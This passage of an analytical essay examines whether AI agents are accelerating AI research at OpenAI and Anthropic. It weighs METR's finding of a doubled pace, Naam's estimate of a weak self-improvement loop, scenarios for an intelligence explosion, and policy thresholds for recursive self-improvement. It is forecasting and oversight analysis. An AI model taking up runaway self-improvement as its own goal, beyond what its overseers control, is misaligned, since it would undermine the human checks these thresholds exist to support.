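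People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. Researchers who work on the first stage of training said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

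OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, the agents increase the team's effective labour by about 67%. With the earlier model's return to effort, λ = 0.7, this would make research about 1.4 times as fast. The estimate is crude because it assumes that people know what their agents are worth and that team members are interchangeable, but it is far below twelve.

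The effect on finished models looks smaller still. The same Russian article reports that frontier progress has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since the end of 2024. (These points are much smaller than the units in which GPT-4 scored 1.60.) An average over more than a year could hide a recent acceleration, and the two estimates cover overlapping periods, but OpenAI's figures don't show the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

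### Naam's case that the loop is weak

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If by strength he means the loop gain, which has to reach 1 for that to happen, his estimate implies a current gain between 0.1 and 0.2.

Part of Naam's case is that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. A rule of thumb from Epoch AI implies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. But in OpenAI's records of actual research from January to July, Naam found that agents reached 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Even on shorter tasks, they succeeded without human help only 86% of the time.

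Naam accepts that some gap is normal because researchers' tasks differ from those in a benchmark. But he has a good argument that we can't use benchmark scores to predict when AI will be able to do research alone. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report needed at least one human intervention, and fully automated research would have to link many such tasks.

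AI can also strengthen the loop by assisting human researchers. Naam points to a graph from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly through AI assistance. If METR is right about the cause, a company can get a large speed-up before AI completes any research project on its own.

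METR's figures also allow a rough comparison with Naam's estimate. If computing power grows steadily, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 eventually makes software progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, by the earlier formula 1/(1 − gain). If AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and the whole effect comes from steady feedback, the gain is about 0.4. If software accounts for only half of progress, the gain has to be about 0.6.

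These figures are higher than Naam's but still below 1. They assume steady feedback, which the measurements don't establish. Some of Anthropic's speed-up could have come from a single large improvement in its tools, in which case the gain could be as low as Naam thinks. If the feedback has only recently begun, the gain could be higher.

Naam warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same. Believers in recursive self-improvement have underestimated it too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who discussed automated AI research on Patel's podcast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate is well above that range. A forecaster who underestimates the first speed-up may still be right that the feedback loop is too weak to cause runaway progress, but has less reason to be confident.

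### Three futures that start with the same doubling

We would see a doubled pace of AI research whether or not an intelligence explosion were beginning.

Suppose a company's research effort doubles every year, its return to effort (λ) is 0.7 and ideas get harder to find at the rate β = 1. Its software efficiency then grows by 0.7 doublings a year. The company adopts coding agents that immediately make its research effort 2.7 times as large, which doubles the pace of progress. If the agents never improve, effort goes back to doubling every year. The pace falls to 1.4 times its old level after one year, 1.2 times after two and 1.1 times after three, because the company has used up the easier ideas sooner. It keeps the efficiency it gained, but its pace returns to 0.7 doublings a year.

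Now suppose the agents do improve, and the gain around the loop is 0.5. The pace can stay at twice its old level as long as the company keeps adding computers at the same rate. With a gain above 1, the pace would keep rising even if the company stopped adding computers. In the first month after the doubling, nobody could tell these three cases apart by looking at the pace.

An earlier speedup in AI progress came from developers finding a better kind of model and had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warned that the measures focused heavily on mathematics and programming, so AI may not have improved as quickly at tasks that are harder to check.

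Companies are also putting much more money and computing power into research. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October, the figure was $2,400. If it kept quadrupling every two months, it would reach about $2.5 million a day by the following August, so growth at this rate can't last long. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown significantly too. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it doesn't cover the cost of running agents.

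Better AI can help pay for this expansion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annual rate in 2026.

Even an accelerating total can be misleading. Todd observes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Each company's growth rate stays the same, but the total accelerates because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year.

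The clearest evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be AI progress that kept accelerating while a company held its staff, computing power and spending fixed. No company has a commercial reason to try this. The next best evidence would come from tracking all of these inputs over several years and checking whether progress accelerates more than changes in the inputs can explain. METR had access to data on many of these inputs at Anthropic, but only about one year of acceleration to examine.

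METR didn't find any obstacle likely to stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It looked for limits in algorithms, data, and the computing power needed for training and experiments. METR changed its view of these limits several times as it learned more details, so it isn't confident that it found every important one. Mowshowitz is much more worried and writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

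Such extrapolations are useful warnings, but they assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which OpenAI's table gives some reason to doubt. The extrapolations also forecast when AI will be able to do the work, but even a fully automated laboratory can have a loop gain below 1.

### Better researchers without much better models

Anthropic's unreleased models offer a small test of whether skill at AI research rises together with other abilities. In August the company published a risk report about Model 2, a system it was using only internally. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on the AECI than Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of normal progress. But on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 did far better than Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8%.

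The two comparisons use different earlier models, so they don't show exactly how much the abilities diverged. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it wanted Model 2 for research. If so, this is an early example of the loop Cunningham and colleagues described, which is driven by narrow capabilities while broad ones lag behind.

A general index could miss the start of a self-improvement loop. Someone watching only the AECI would have seen a very small step from Mythos 5 to Model 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much its development was accelerating.

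### Which threshold a policy should use

The acceleration at Anthropic is what *Iron Makes Iron* called weak recursion, because people are still in charge of the research. A law that applied only to strong recursion, which happens without people, would not have covered a doubling of the pace at one of the leading companies.

METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also thought the company's staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

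Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company can meet by either observing such a speed-up or expecting one. After METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

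Cotra and Anthropic can disagree about whether roughly the same doubling is dramatic. Their disagreement doesn't change whether the threshold applies, since an expected speed-up is enough. Including expected speed-ups is sensible, because a company that waited for proof of a self-sustaining loop might get it only after several more generations of models.

This threshold is based on the pace of progress, so a company could cross it through a single large improvement that later fades, without the loop gain passing 1. But pace is more practical for a policy because people can at least estimate it, whereas nobody has precisely measured the loop gain at an AI company.

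OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. It says that publishing these figures doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, and in September it acknowledged that it didn't yet know how to do so safely. Its reports already cover success rates, spending and where ideas came from. To estimate how strong the self-improvement loop is, outsiders would also need to know how much computing power the company used for research, how many people it employed, and how much each generation of AI improved the next.

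The loop in which AI speeds up AI research may be hard to slow. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models after finding early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Chips allocated to training experiments with these models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers used the freed chips for other work, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore leave the total amount of AI research almost unchanged, though the work that continues may be less dangerous.

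### Whether it matters if there is an explosion

Noah Smith is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and isn't sure the question matters much in practice. He argues that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them, even without an intelligence explosion.

How right this is depends on how much further AI has to go. Suppose progress doubled from 14 index points a year to 28. It might then stay at 28, or double again at the end of each year, as in an intelligence explosion. The table shows how long AI would take to gain 42 points and 420 points in each case.

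| Further progress needed | At the old pace | At twice the old pace | If the doubled pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 points | 3 years | 1.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 420 points | 30 years | 15 years | 4 years |

An explosion would reach the nearer goal only three months sooner than a steady doubled pace. If another 42 points would let AI help a novice make a weapon, governments should prepare in much the same way whether or not they expect an explosion, and Smith's argument holds. An explosion would reach the distant goal eleven years sooner, so someone who thinks the most dangerous systems are still far beyond today's has good reason to care whether the loop can sustain itself.
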